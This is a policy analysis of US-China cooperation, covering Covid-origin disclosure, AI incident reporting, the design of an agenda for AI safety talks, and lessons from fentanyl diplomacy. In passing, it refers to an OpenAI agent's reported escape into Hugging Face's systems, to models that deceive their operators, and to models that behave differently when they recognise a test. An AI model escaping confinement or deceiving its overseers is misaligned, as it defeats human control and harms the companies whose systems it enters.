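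WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), by an advisory group of independent scientists, gives the fullest account of what China did and did not share about the virus that causes Covid-19.

| What investigators wanted | What they got |
|---|---|
| The virus's full genome | Public on 11 January 2020, though laboratories may have had it earlier |
| Data on the first patients | A description of 174 cases from December 2019, about a third linked to the Huanan seafood market |
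| Tests of stored blood | Results for 43,850 samples from before 2020, none with antibodies to the virus |
| Hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients | Not provided |
| Details of the animals sold at Wuhan's markets | Not provided |
| Laboratory audits, biosafety records and staff health records | Refused |

China shared a good deal, including the blood tests, which the 2021 mission had recommended. But Chinese scientists did those tests and reported the results, whereas the items China refused would have let outsiders look for themselves. The genome may have been released without the government's approval. Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, released it through a foreign colleague, and the authorities closed his laboratory for "rectification" the next day.

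Cooperation on investigating the origin of COVID-19 largely ended in July 2021, when WHO proposed a new phase of research that included Wuhan's laboratories. Chinese officials said they would not engage with a "conspiracy theory", according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*. In an April 2025 white paper, China's government said the work in China was finished and suggested similar investigations of laboratories in other countries.

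WHO did not get everything it asked for from other governments either. It requested the data behind the American agencies' reports on the origin but did not receive it. Germany replied that it was still preparing its own report. The advisory group had no original raw data from any source.

### The dispute over the origin

Scientists and intelligence agencies take two explanations most seriously. One is that people caught the virus from infected animals, perhaps through the wildlife trade. The other is a research accident, in a laboratory or while collecting samples in the field. The table gives each party's latest stated position and how confident it says it is.

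| Party | Position | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| WHO's advisory group, June 2025 | Animal origin best supported; laboratory accident neither ruled out nor proved | No level given; origin "inconclusive" |
| US National Intelligence Council and four agencies | Infected animal | Low, in 2021 |
| FBI and US Energy Department | Laboratory-associated incident | Low to moderate |
| CIA, January 2025 | Research-related origin more likely; both plausible | Low |
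| One other US agency, 2023 | Undecided | None |
| Chinese government, April 2025 | Arrived from abroad on frozen goods | None stated |

The American positions other than the CIA's come from ODNI (2023), the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies. The FBI's and Energy Department's levels of confidence come from the Los Angeles Times' *COVID-19 origins remain a mystery, declassified report shows* (2023). All the agencies agreed that China had not developed the virus as a weapon. ODNI reported that researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology did some experiments on SARS-like viruses at biosafety level 2, and probably took inadequate precautions at least some of the time. But it knew of no specific accident that could have started the pandemic, and had no indication that the institute held the virus beforehand.

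The previously undecided CIA took a position after its director, William Burns, asked analysts for a clear determination, according to KSL's *CIA now says COVID-19 'more likely' to have come from lab*. Fortune (2025) explains that "low confidence" suggests the evidence is "deficient, inconclusive or contradictory". The Chinese view that frozen goods carried the virus to Wuhan also has a weakness, since WHO's advisory group found no new evidence for it.

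Politicians have been more certain than their agencies. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the "true origins" of Covid-19, which goes further than any of the agencies. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the departing director of national intelligence, released documents and accused Anthony Fauci, a former senior health official, of pressing agencies to favour an animal origin. The Jerusalem Post's *Gabbard accuses Fauci of orchestrating COVID cover-up* reports her accusations but no new assessment of the origin.

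Members of WHO's group also disagreed with each other. Those from China, Russia and Cambodia asked not to be listed as authors on the 2025 report, and one listed author objected to evaluating the possibility of a laboratory accident at all. In Nature's *COVID's origins*, 23 of the 27 original members stood by the finding that most published evidence points to an animal origin.

### New rules on both sides

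In September 2023 the US health department barred the Wuhan Institute of Virology from federal funding for ten years because it had refused to hand over laboratory notebooks that American officials requested. The US had helped pay for some of the institute's research on bat coronaviruses. Punishing a refusal to disclose is reasonable, but the institute had received no federal money since 2020, so it lost little, and Washington gave up the chance to use future grants to obtain records.

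President Trump went further in May 2025, when he signed an executive order ending federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, other "countries of concern", and countries with inadequate oversight. In gain-of-function experiments, scientists give an organism new abilities, such as spreading more easily. The order does not help Americans learn what Chinese laboratories do with Chinese money. Trump had also given notice in January 2025 that the United States would leave WHO, the body through which both countries receive outbreak reports.

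The two governments did renew the Science and Technology Agreement in December 2024, for five years and in a narrower form. It now covers only basic research between government bodies, with new terms on researchers' safety and access to data. It excludes critical and emerging technologies, and Washington counts AI among them, so joint AI safety research would need a separate arrangement.

China's Biosecurity Law, in effect since April 2021, forbids anyone to conceal, falsify or delay a required report of an infectious disease, or to stop another person from reporting one. Only designated government bodies may announce major biosecurity incidents. The law therefore strengthens the duty to report to Beijing, while keeping Beijing in control of what the public and other countries are told.

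Scientists got somewhat further than their governments. In 2021, while US and Chinese officials were accusing each other over the pandemic, Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in Baltimore and a worldwide network of science academies completed the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, ten principles for codes of conduct in biological research. The guidelines are voluntary and do not require scientists to report accidents. But they give laboratories in both countries a common text that neither government objects to, and China has promoted them at meetings on the Biological Weapons Convention.

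### Local concealment, central control and fear of blame

Though people often attribute China's poor accident reporting to a single habit of secrecy, three explanations fit different parts of the record, and each implies a different remedy.

Local officials may hide bad news from Beijing, an explanation that fits the first weeks of Covid-19 best. On 3 January 2020 Wuhan police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the disease. After SARS, China had built an online system that let hospitals report directly to national officials, but it failed to alert Beijing early. American intelligence agencies judged that if a laboratory accident started the pandemic, Chinese officials were probably unaware of it for the first months. ODNI also reported that China's National Security Commission investigated the Wuhan institute in early 2020 and took blood from its researchers,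 which suggests that Beijing did not already know what had happened there. The local explanation has limits, though, because Wuhan's mayor said on state television that January that he had needed authorisation to release information.

Beijing may also withhold what it knows. Once China's central government had taken charge of the outbreak, local officials could no longer be the main obstacle, because the central government controlled access to the genetic sequences, the laboratory records and the results of its own investigation. Institute officials told the WHO mission that all the staff blood tests were negative, but outsiders could not check this. The H7N9 samples also suggest that Beijing withholds information, because national authorities had known about the virus for years.

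Hardly anyone abroad was accusing China of anything in early January 2020, so fear of blame does not explain the slow release of the genome. It explains later events better. In April 2020 Australia called for an international inquiry, and within weeks China began restricting Australian exports, though it denied a connection. China still received the WHO mission in early 2021, but it rejected the next phase that July, two months after President Biden publicly ordered a new intelligence review of the virus's origin.

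The U.S. Intelligence Community attributed China's resistance partly to frustration at political pressure and partly to "China's government's own uncertainty about where an investigation could lead". This is an American interpretation of Chinese motives, but it fits the dates. It means that a refusal is weak evidence of guilt, because a government that doesn't know whether its laboratory was at fault has almost as much reason to keep investigators out as one that knows it was.

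None of these explanations involves using cooperation as leverage. China has not offered the Wuhan records in exchange for a concession on something else, and there is no evidence that a concession would produce them. American negotiators who treat every failure to report as a bargaining move may offer concessions to officials who mainly want to avoid blame.

### Who would report an AI accident

In either country, the first people to learn of a serious AI accident would probably be engineers or security staff at the company that built the model. Sometimes the company whose computers the model had entered would learn of it first, like Hugging Face in the OpenAI case. The news would then have to pass through managers and lawyers to a regulator, and from the regulator to officials who talk to the other government, before it could be shared over the planned incident channel.

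In China, local officials may not want to report an accident at an AI company they favour, because city and provincial governments compete to attract such companies. In the United States, the company itself is the more obvious obstacle to reporting, because disclosure could bring lawsuits and help competitors.

Both countries already require some incidents to be reported. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives the largest AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It also protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. The Chinese rules would cover an AI model that broke into other systems, but perhaps not one that deceived its operators and did no visible damage.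 Neither country's rules require anyone to warn the other country.

Deadlines alone won't be enough, as Wuhan showed. Engineers and managers are more likely to report an accident if hiding it is worse for them than having it. The Chinese cybersecurity rules allow lighter treatment for operators that took reasonable precautions and reported on time. Officials could have drawn the opposite lesson from the punishments of 2004. The United States has long given pilots limited protection from penalties when they report their own mistakes, and could do the same for AI developers.

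Governments need a similar reason to report to each other. China disclosed the 2004 outbreak in April, but WHO did not publish its findings on the likely cause until July. A government reporting an AI accident could likewise start with what the other side must do to protect itself, and leave cause and fault until later. It would also need to leave out sensitive know-how. A government may not send a second warning if its first is used against it, for example to argue for new export controls in Washington or as propaganda in Beijing.

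Outsiders can check some of this. Any competent laboratory can study a virus that crosses a border, and Thailand confirmed a case of the new coronavirus on 13 January 2020, when China was still reporting no clear evidence of spread between people. An AI agent that enters other companies' systems likewise leaves records on computers its developer does not control. Many Chinese companies publish models that researchers anywhere can download and test, while Chinese researchers usually have only limited access to the leading American models. For an accident involving an unreleased model that never leaves the company, outsiders would have to rely on employees, or on inspectors the company had already let in.

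Investigators can only use evidence that has been kept. Chinese authorities closed the Huanan market on 1 January 2020, and investigators never found an infected animal from it. The two governments could agree that after a serious AI accident, each would order the company involved to preserve its logs and a copy of the model. Neither would have to show these to the other, but they would still exist if both later agreed to an investigation.

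## Choosing the agenda and the delegation

Before officials can discuss accident reporting with the other country, they have to win an argument at home about whether to talk to it at all. In Washington this argument does not follow party lines. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Semafor quoted three senators on the proposed AI talks. James Lankford, a Republican, supported the talks. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, was very wary.

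### Whether to talk at all

Blumenthal worries mainly about the theft of intellectual property. There is no public case of know-how passing to China through the official AI talks, but there has been little opportunity, because the governments have held only two sessions, one of them a small part of a round of trade talks. The copying that American agencies complain about most, distillation, requires only access to a model's outputs. When the agencies made their accusation in early September 2026, the two governments had met on AI once in more than two years, so staying away from talks had not prevented the copying. Regular technical exchanges would still create more chances for leaks than either session did.

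Talks can also make people feel safer than they are. Kimmel notes that drawn-out negotiations delay changes to the status quo, which in some fields is almost certainly what China wants. The two governments may mean different things by the same words. In July 2026 Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable", which could mean protecting users or protecting Chinese technology from foreign threats.

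Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding on military AI comes closest so far to false reassurance. He calls the understanding a major achievement, although China has not confirmed it. AsiaOne reported that he gave a narrower version in the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Human commanders already order major operations, so under that version China may have given up nothing. But Washington has not visibly become less cautious. Bessent also said that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

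The third fear is that talks will lead Washington to relax its chip controls. Washington has relaxed some of them, but through trade diplomacy. By the May summit, the United States had eased controls on some AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, and China had suspended its own controls on rare earths and critical minerals until November, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. The AI dialogue did not yet exist. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reports that Greer said chip controls did not come up in Beijing. In November the United States tightened the controls three days before the presidents met. The AI talks have therefore not weakened the controls so far, but they now take place among trade negotiators.

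Former officials who favour dialogue mostly argue that the United States would learn from the talks. Chow reported that Jeannette Chu, the former export control attaché, called dialogue a matter of "self-preservation" and said it shows Americans where China is going with AI and what has succeeded or failed there. This benefit is harder to test, because officials rarely publish what they learn. In Geneva, the Americans already knew how strongly the Chinese objected to the chip controls before the Chinese made it clear.

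Outsiders can also learn much without official talks. Singer (2026) mentions in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results were similar to his company's. Meetings are more useful for finding out which officials have authority and which concerns they consider serious enough to raise. NASA sent collision warnings to China for years without knowing whether anyone read them, and a few meetings might have been enough to find out.

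Neither the harm nor the benefit has been large so far. That is enough to justify a limited exchange, which takes few resources and which either side can stop, but it would not justify a dialogue in which the United States accepted limits on its own AI development.

### What the talks should aim for

People who favour talks want quite different things from them. MacCarthy and Schonander want specialists from the two governments to meet regularly and compare how they test models and reduce risks. The first topics would be cyberattacks, AI help with making weapons, and reliability failures, such as defective code that could damage critical infrastructure. They do not want the talks to aim for a treaty or even shared norms.

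Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes "parallel" action, in which each government adopts safety measures for its own reasons and tells the other about them. MacCarthy and Schonander endorse this idea and offer the Lima statement as a model. Biden and Xi each had their own reasons for keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, so their officials only had to negotiate when and how to announce that position. At a Brookings event in October, Sheehan said the best near-term outcome might be "short of cooperation" but more than unbridled competition, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

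Parallel action is limited because neither government will do more than its own interests justify. For example, a company that delays a model for safety tests loses more if its foreign rival does not delay too. A bargain between the governments would help most with measures like this, but Sheehan's approach excludes such bargains.

Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, wants a "crisis management mechanism" with agreed red lines on cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by third parties. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander thought it was unreasonable to expect this much from the next phase. Two months later the presidents agreed to set up an incident channel, which is a large part of what Triolo proposed. The only red line the governments have published is the one on nuclear weapons.

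McGuire's goals include agreements that would put "some constraints on China's development of AI" and modest ones on American capabilities. He thinks this goal has to wait because nobody could verify limits on Chinese AI at present. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, was asked at the Brookings event whether arms control suited AI at this stage. He answered, "The short answer is no," and said the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need.

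| Aim | What each side must trust | What each side must check |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of technical practice (MacCarthy and Schonander) | That the other will not misuse what it hears | Whether a testing method works, which it can find out at home |
| Parallel action (Sheehan) | Very little, since neither side's measures depend on the other's | Nothing, although published results would help |
| Red lines and crisis management (Triolo) | That the other will answer a warning and report honestly | Who caused an incident |
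| Limits on both sides (McGuire) | That the other will hold back even when this is costly | Models, chips and training, probably with inspections |

A government needs to choose its aim before it chooses its delegation. Engineers can compare tests, but they need someone like a vice-premier to commit their country to a red line, and a vice-premier probably cannot judge a test. Bessent seems to want both a technical exchange and a crisis mechanism, so he will need both kinds of people. According to 信報's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, he said in September that he hoped the two sides could agree on the main risks, and he mentioned agents that escape control and non-state actors, including those in cyberspace.

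### Evidence on which topics could work

Kimmel's poll of seven former US officials and six participants in unofficial talks is the most direct evidence, though it is small. The respondents gave each of the twelve topics two scores from 1 to 5, one for feasibility, allowing for the many ways such dialogues fail, and one for value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

Four topics did best when Kimmel combined the two ratings:

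- the risk that current or near-future models help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- biosecurity controls on models;
- risks from non-state actors;
- nuclear risk.

The participants in unofficial talks were more hopeful than the former officials and saw the topics as more urgent. Of these four topics, the former officials gave better than even odds only to nuclear risk. The other three, all about misuse, were therefore included because of their importance or the optimism of people who have not had to negotiate with China for a government. Kimmel explains that the two governments' interests generally align on these three and that experts can discuss them in technical terms. That is plausible, but the former officials presumably considered this when they gave their lower ratings.

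With so few respondents, the exact order means little. If one of the seven former officials changed a rating from 2 to 4, the group's average would rise by almost 0.3 points.

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground by comparing 44 government and company documents, which they collected in April 2024 and most of which had been published since 2023. Researchers fluent in English and Chinese read the documents line by line and marked each passage that dealt with a risk or a way of governing AI. Two authors then independently graded how far the two countries' documents agreed on each subject. Strong overlap meant consistent agreement, moderate overlap meant partial agreement with notable differences, and weak overlap meant fundamental differences.

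They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. Transparency towards users was among the strongest areas of overlap, since both countries' standards call for giving people information about the AI systems they use. The documents also overlapped on making systems reliable, involving many kinds of organisations in governance, and using AI to improve safety.

The study usefully leaves out international declarations, in which governments tend to be polite to each other. But about two thirds of the documents were Chinese, and the American company documents came only from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The researchers did not calculate how consistently different people marked the passages. Many of the American passages came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded.

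More importantly for a negotiator, agreement on paper does not show that the two countries need each other's cooperation. The United States can require transparency towards American users whether or not China does the same for Chinese users. The subjects on which each country depends on the other, such as biological weapons, are also harder to discuss openly. The study is more useful for finding subjects on which the delegations would understand each other. It also cannot fully confirm the poll's results, because Kimmel took some of the twelve topics from the poll.

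### Who went to Geneva

Americans often blame the disappointing Geneva meeting of 2024 on a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese foreign-policy officials. Singer, MacCarthy and Schonander all describe the meeting this way.

The White House's list of participants does not fit this account very well. *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024) names six Chinese bodies, only two of which specialise in foreign policy. The other four, which include the science ministry and the internet regulator, fund, plan or regulate AI in China. Policy officials, not engineers, led the American side.

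The American half of the account is also disputed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the necessary technical expertise was "sorely lacking in Geneva" and blames the channel's collapse mainly on the use of generalist diplomats and National Security Council staff. If that is right, neither country sent enough people who knew how to test a frontier model. MacCarthy and Schonander also write that the meeting focused on military AI, which neither government's readout mentioned.

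According to Geopolitechs, the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese delegation, with the technical agencies in support. The Chinese also objected to American restrictions, so the usual account is right about who led the delegation and what it wanted. The White House list names only agencies, so it doesn't show whether a ministry sent an engineer or somebody from its international office who had never tested a model.

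Before the next round, each government should therefore ask the other for its delegates' names and job descriptions as well as a list of ministries. It should also ask what the other side wants from the meeting, because even if the experts in Geneva had been better matched, their leaders would still have come for different reasons.

### Treasury in the lead

The lead agency calls the preparatory meetings, decides which other agencies attend, and usually decides what counts as success. Diplomats and security officials ran the talks in 2024, and the economic negotiators Bessent and He Lifeng run them now. Bessent has the job because Trump put him in charge of the trade negotiations that led to the AI dialogue.

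The main advantage is access to the two presidents. Within a week of Bessent's proposal, they agreed to create an incident channel. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the October event that a "green light from the top" matters particularly in China, where it allows other officials to start talking. A vice-premier who negotiates for Xi is well placed to get that approval.

Bessent has less to offer on AI. Asia Society points out that the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI and that his small staff will struggle to coordinate all the agencies that want a seat. The people who know most about testing models work elsewhere and have little authority. Most are at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which tests models under voluntary agreements with companies. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days because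 he had worked for Anthropic. Energy Department laboratories have tested Anthropic's models since 2024 to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. China doesn't have an evaluator of frontier models with clear authority either.

The Commerce Department also runs the chip export controls, so if its senior officials attend, Chinese delegates have good reason to raise the controls with them. The United States could send CAISI's testers without the officials who write the controls, and tell the Chinese in advance that the testers cannot discuss export controls.

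Putting AI under the trade negotiators could also draw it into a trade bargain. On the September evening when Bessent presented the incident proposal, he and Greer announced that the two countries would start up a Board of Trade to negotiate tariff cuts (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system*). China's Ministry of Commerce said that follow-up work would continue under the economic and trade mechanism (华尔街见闻). There is no public evidence that either government has since traded a concession on AI for one on tariffs or chips. But Chinese commentators do connect the subjects. On 12 November, a China Daily editorial accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting AI cooperation while restricting high-technology exports to China.

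So far the economic negotiators seem more likely to neglect AI than to bargain with it. Bessent, Greer and He held a video call on 6 November, the month the next AI exchange was due. The Chinese summary, carried by China National Radio, included China's "serious concern" about recent American trade restrictions but did not mention AI. The Board of Trade first met on 13 November, Ng reported, but the AI round is still unconfirmed. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, so renewing it will compete with AI for the same officials' time over the next few weeks.

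The alternatives have drawbacks too. The State Department's arms control bureau knows about escalation and strategic stability, but Asia Society doubts that an arms control approach would suit the testing and release of commercial models. A White House team would have the president's attention, but the last one left with the administration that appointed it. Keeping Bessent and He as sponsors is probably the best choice, provided each appoints a deputy for AI who has no part in the tariff talks. The deputies should have their own meeting schedule, so that a delay in trade talks over soybeans does not automatically delay the work on AI.

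### A worked agenda for two days

The following agenda is meant for an exchange of technical practice, with one session to prepare for crises. It assumes that the two governments have already exchanged names.

| Session | From the United States | From China | Result to aim for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, first hour: opening statements | Bessent's deputy for AI | He's deputy for AI | Each side has stated its grievances |
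| Rest of day 1: testing whether models help with biological or nuclear weapons | CAISI; Energy Department laboratories | Ministry of Science and Technology; Shanghai AI Lab | A list of the kinds of test each side runs, and a date to compare methods |
| Day 2, morning: security holes in open-source software | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency; software maintainers | Industry ministry; internet regulator; software maintainers | A short list of programs both countries rely on, with a contact for each |
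| Day 2, afternoon: agents that escape control | CAISI; State Department; company engineers | Internet regulator; Foreign Ministry; company engineers | The points in one past incident at which a warning would have helped |

Testing AI models for weapons-related abilities gets the most time because it did well in the poll and neither government wants those abilities to spread. China's AI safety framework lists nuclear, biological and chemical misuse as a risk. The delegates would discuss how to design a test and judge its results, without sharing the test questions or the biology behind them. American officials should review the plan with the AI companies first, as Singer recommends, to avoid giving away trade secrets or information that would help an attacker.

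Open-source software is a more cautious choice. The former officials thought progress on it likely, and both countries run the same code. But cyber operations are contentious because American agencies accuse China of breaking into critical infrastructure. The morning should therefore cover only vulnerabilities that are already public and how to get them fixed faster. The National Security Agency has some of the best American experts, but it should not attend, because Chinese delegates would reasonably assume that it had come to collect intelligence.

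For the last session, the delegates could work through the OpenAI agent's reported escape into Hugging Face's systems. Chan suggests starting with "selective sharing", which could include discussions of public information, and this case is public. The Chinese company Z.ai could also contribute, because its model helped to contain the agent. Engineers could compare how they confine models during tests and how they deal with models that behave differently when they recognise a test, two problems that Sheehan wants the countries to discuss.

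Several subjects should stay off the agenda:

- **Export controls.** The trade negotiators already have a place to discuss them, and the engineers in these sessions could not change them.
- **Chinese access to restricted American models.** Triolo calls this "politically radioactive" in Washington. A request would probably end in a refusal that soured the rest of the round.
- **Limits on open models.** Most Chinese companies publish their models, so Beijing would see pressure on this as an attempt to hold them back. The Trump administration also encourages American companies to publish open models. Delegates could still compare ways of making such models safer.
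- **Distillation and model theft.** American officials have good reason to complain, but an accusation would take over a technical session. They can raise it in the opening hour.
- **Censorship and the UN's role in AI.** The two governments will not agree on these, and the three technical sessions can go ahead without agreement.
- **Nuclear and other military uses.** Nuclear risk is the hardest omission to defend, since the former officials rated its chances well. But nobody in these delegations would control nuclear weapons, and the People's Liberation Army would need to take part in any serious discussion. Defence officials should handle it separately, starting with whether China accepts Bessent's account of Shenzhen.

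Either side may still raise an excluded subject, as China did in Geneva with "issues of concern to each side". The opening hour is there so that delegates instructed to complain can do so, report home that they have, and then let the engineers work.

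## Answering a demand for payment or a threat to walk out

American negotiators need only listen politely when a Chinese delegate complains about export controls, but they have to decide how to respond if the delegate threatens to stop work unless Washington lifts the controls. Diplomats in this position have refused, made concessions, threatened to retaliate, tried to keep the subject separate from other disputes, or turned to other countries. Counternarcotics cooperation is the most useful case because the United States tried both concessions and pressure with China within two years.

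### What one payment buys

In a hypothetical example of issue linkage, cooperation on a shared danger is worth 5 a year to Washington and 2 a year to Beijing. Beijing says it will stop cooperating unless Washington makes a concession on another subject, and Washington loses 3 with each concession.

| What happens that year | Washington's result | Beijing's gain from the cooperation |
|---|---|---|
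| Washington refuses, Beijing stays | 5 | 2 |
| Washington refuses, Beijing leaves | 0 | 0 |
| Washington pays once | 5 − 3 = 2 | 2 |
| Washington pays twice | 5 − 6 = −1 | 2 |

Making one concession leaves Washington better off than losing the cooperation, but making a second leaves it worse off. When Beijing makes its second demand, Washington can't recover the 3 it gave up the first time, so it seems to face the same choice as before, whether to give up 3 for something worth 5. A government that considers each demand separately can keep conceding long after it should have stopped. Before the first concession, it needs to judge whether conceding will invite another demand. If one concession settled the matter for three years, Washington would give up 3 and get 15.

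Beijing loses 2 by walking out, so its threat is credible only if it expects to gain more than 2 elsewhere. The gain might be a concession that Washington makes later to get the talks back, or American politicians becoming more cautious over Taiwan. Washington also has to guess how likely a walkout is. If it puts the chance below 60%, refusing is better on average than meeting the demand even once, because a 40% chance of keeping 5 is worth the same as a certain 2.

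The other responses change these numbers. With a counter-threat, Beijing would lose more than 2 by leaving. With help from other countries, Washington would lose less than 5 if Beijing left. Insulation keeps gains and losses on other subjects out of the calculation. Negotiators have no such numbers, but they can usually tell which country would lose more if the cooperation ended.

### Refusal, in an essay and in office

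The best-known argument for refusing to trade concessions for cooperation is *Competition Without Catastrophe* (2019), a Foreign Affairs essay by Jake Sullivan and Kurt Campbell, who had both served in the Obama administration. They wrote that Washington had usually tried to cooperate with China first and compete second, while Beijing competed first and tied its offers of cooperation to American concessions. If Washington seemed too eager, they argued, cooperation would become a bargaining chip. They therefore advised Washington to lead with competition, then offer cooperation, and "refuse to negotiate any linkages" between Chinese help on global problems and American interests. They assumed that both countries needed the cooperation, so China would eventually return to it without American concessions.

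In January 2021 Sullivan became President Biden's national security adviser, and Campbell took charge of Asia policy at the White House. The administration refused China's political demands over climate talks, which resumed in 2023 with no known concession. According to Singer, it also refused to trade chips for AI safety promises in 2024.

The United States made a concession to restart work with China against fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that was killing tens of thousands of Americans a year. In November 2023 the Commerce Department took a Chinese police institute off a trade blacklist. The South China Morning Post's *China 'not willing' to cooperate on fentanyl crisis* reports that Matthew Axelrod, a senior Commerce official, testified to Congress that the blacklisting had been "an impediment to getting China's cooperation", and that Cory Mills, a Republican congressman, called the deal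 a "dangerous precedent". Mills asked whether Washington would next drop Huawei from the list in exchange for help on climate change. Sullivan and Campbell had made much the same objection in 2019.

Lifting the restrictions seems to conflict with the 2019 essay, even if a police laboratory's right to buy American equipment is hardly a strategic interest. The department had blacklisted the institute over alleged abuses against Uyghurs, and the essay had called for sanctions on those complicit in detaining them. More likely, Washington gave in because refusing had become too harmful. China had its own reasons to discuss climate, but fentanyl killed few people there, so Beijing could stay away from drug talks with little harm to itself while Americans kept dying.

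### Narcotics: payment, then pressure

The Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026) reports that 97% of the high-purity fentanyl American officials intercepted on its way into the country in 2016 and 2017 came from China. In December 2018 Trump postponed a tariff increase and Xi agreed to control fentanyl-type drugs as a class. The control, which took effect in May 2019, defined the drugs by their chemical structure, so manufacturers could no longer escape it by slightly altering a molecule. Direct shipments from China to the United States almost stopped.

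Mexican gangs then made fentanyl themselves from precursor chemicals, which they bought largely from China. Beijing had kept its promise, but the promise did not cover these chemicals. American deaths from synthetic opioids other than methadone, nearly all of them involving fentanyl, roughly doubled between 2019 and 2022. Fortune (2025) reported that a Chinese court sentenced nine people in late 2019 in the first convictions from a joint investigation into fentanyl smuggling, but that cooperation declined afterward.

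The dispute over the police institute began in May 2020, when the Commerce Department put China's Institute of Forensic Science on the Entity List, which cut it off from most American goods. The listing also covered the National Narcotics Laboratory. Hua Zhendong, an official there, said the listing dealt a severe blow to cooperation and left the staff bewildered, according to China Daily. In 2022 the Chinese ambassador, Qin Gang, called it "shocking" that Washington would sanction an institute whose help it needed, according to FBC News' *Biden removes sanctions from Chinese institute in push for fentanyl help* (2023). So China already had a grievance about counternarcotics when it suspended all work with the United States on the issue in August 2022, giving Pelosi's visit as the reason.

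Washington settled that grievance the day after the Woodside summit. The official notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List Removal* (2023), gives no reason. *US Lifts Sanctions on Chinese Institute to Seek Fentanyl Cooperation* (Ching, 2023) reports that the State Department's spokesperson said the listing had been a barrier to cooperation and that China was willing to take steps against precursor trafficking. Rayhan Asat, a Uyghur human rights lawyer, objected that the treatment of the Uyghurs also mattered to both American parties.

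This concession had two advantages. It removed an obstacle to the work Washington wanted to resume, and Washington could reverse it, since the committee that runs the list needs a unanimous vote to remove a name but only a majority to add one.

China delivered some of what Washington wanted. Within days, its drug authorities warned companies about selling precursors, and the joint working group met in January 2024. In testimony to a congressional subcommittee, *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis*, Liu (2026) says China claims more than a hundred exchanges of information since then. There is no public evidence that Beijing demanded a second concession in 2024. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) closed its offices in Shanghai and Guangzhou that year, which probably made it harder for the agency to use the cooperation that Washington had just made a concession to get.

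Trump instead applied pressure, imposing a 10% tariff on Chinese goods in February 2025 over fentanyl and doubling it in March. The reasoning was that Beijing would act faster if it were penalized for inaction. China retaliated with tariffs and accused Washington of "blackmail", according to Free Malaysia Today's *China takes action on key US fentanyl demands* (2025). Its foreign ministry said the US tariffs had dealt cooperation "a heavy blow", The Washington Times (2025) reported. Beijing saw them as a demand for further concessions. Chinese officials felt they had gone out of their way to help with an American domestic problem and had received tariffs in return, according to CNN (2025).

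Before Trump and Xi met in South Korea that autumn, the Wall Street Journal reported that Washington would halve the tariff if Beijing cut exports of the chemicals, as the introduction to Zha's *Synthetic opioids management in Sino–American relations* notes. Both governments took these steps in November. Three months later, the Supreme Court struck down the rest of the tariff because the emergency law Trump had used did not authorise it.

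The table sets China's main controls beside the events around them.

| Chinese control | In force | What happened around it |
|---|---|---|
| All fentanyl-type drugs | May 2019 | Tariff truce of December 2018 |
| Three precursors | September 2024 | UN listing in 2022; institute taken off the blacklist in 2023 |
| Two more precursors | July 2025 | UN listing in 2024; 20% tariff from March 2025 |
| Export permits for 13 chemicals sent to North America | November 2025 | Summit in South Korea; tariff halved |
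| Three chemicals added | May 2026 | Tariff already struck down; summit in Beijing |
| Two chemicals added | September 2026 | Summit in Washington the same week |

China acted both after concessions and under pressure, and it kept acting after the fentanyl tariff ended. Some pressure remained, because Washington could still impose tariffs under other laws. The last three steps all came within days or weeks of a meeting between the presidents, which suggests that Beijing saves such measures for occasions when it will get credit for them. The size of the American tariff seems to matter less. China's control of two precursors in July 2025 is also weaker evidence that tariffs work than it appears, because a UN convention already obliged China to control them and its government had said in March that the work was under way.

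### What happened to supply and prosecutions

American deaths involving synthetic opioids fell from 72,776 in 2023 to 47,735 in 2024, and to about 37,400 in 2025, according to provisional figures for that year. If Chinese controls caused much of this decline, they saved more lives than any other US-China cooperation in these years.

Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, think fentanyl became scarce, possibly because of events in China. Petrova (2026) describes their evidence in *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock*. The purity of seized powder fell from about 25% to 11% by the end of 2024, and seizures fell by 37%. Reddit users began complaining of a "drought" in July 2023. Deaths also fell in Canada, where gangs make their own fentanyl from imported chemicals, so a cause inside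 Mexico would not explain both declines.

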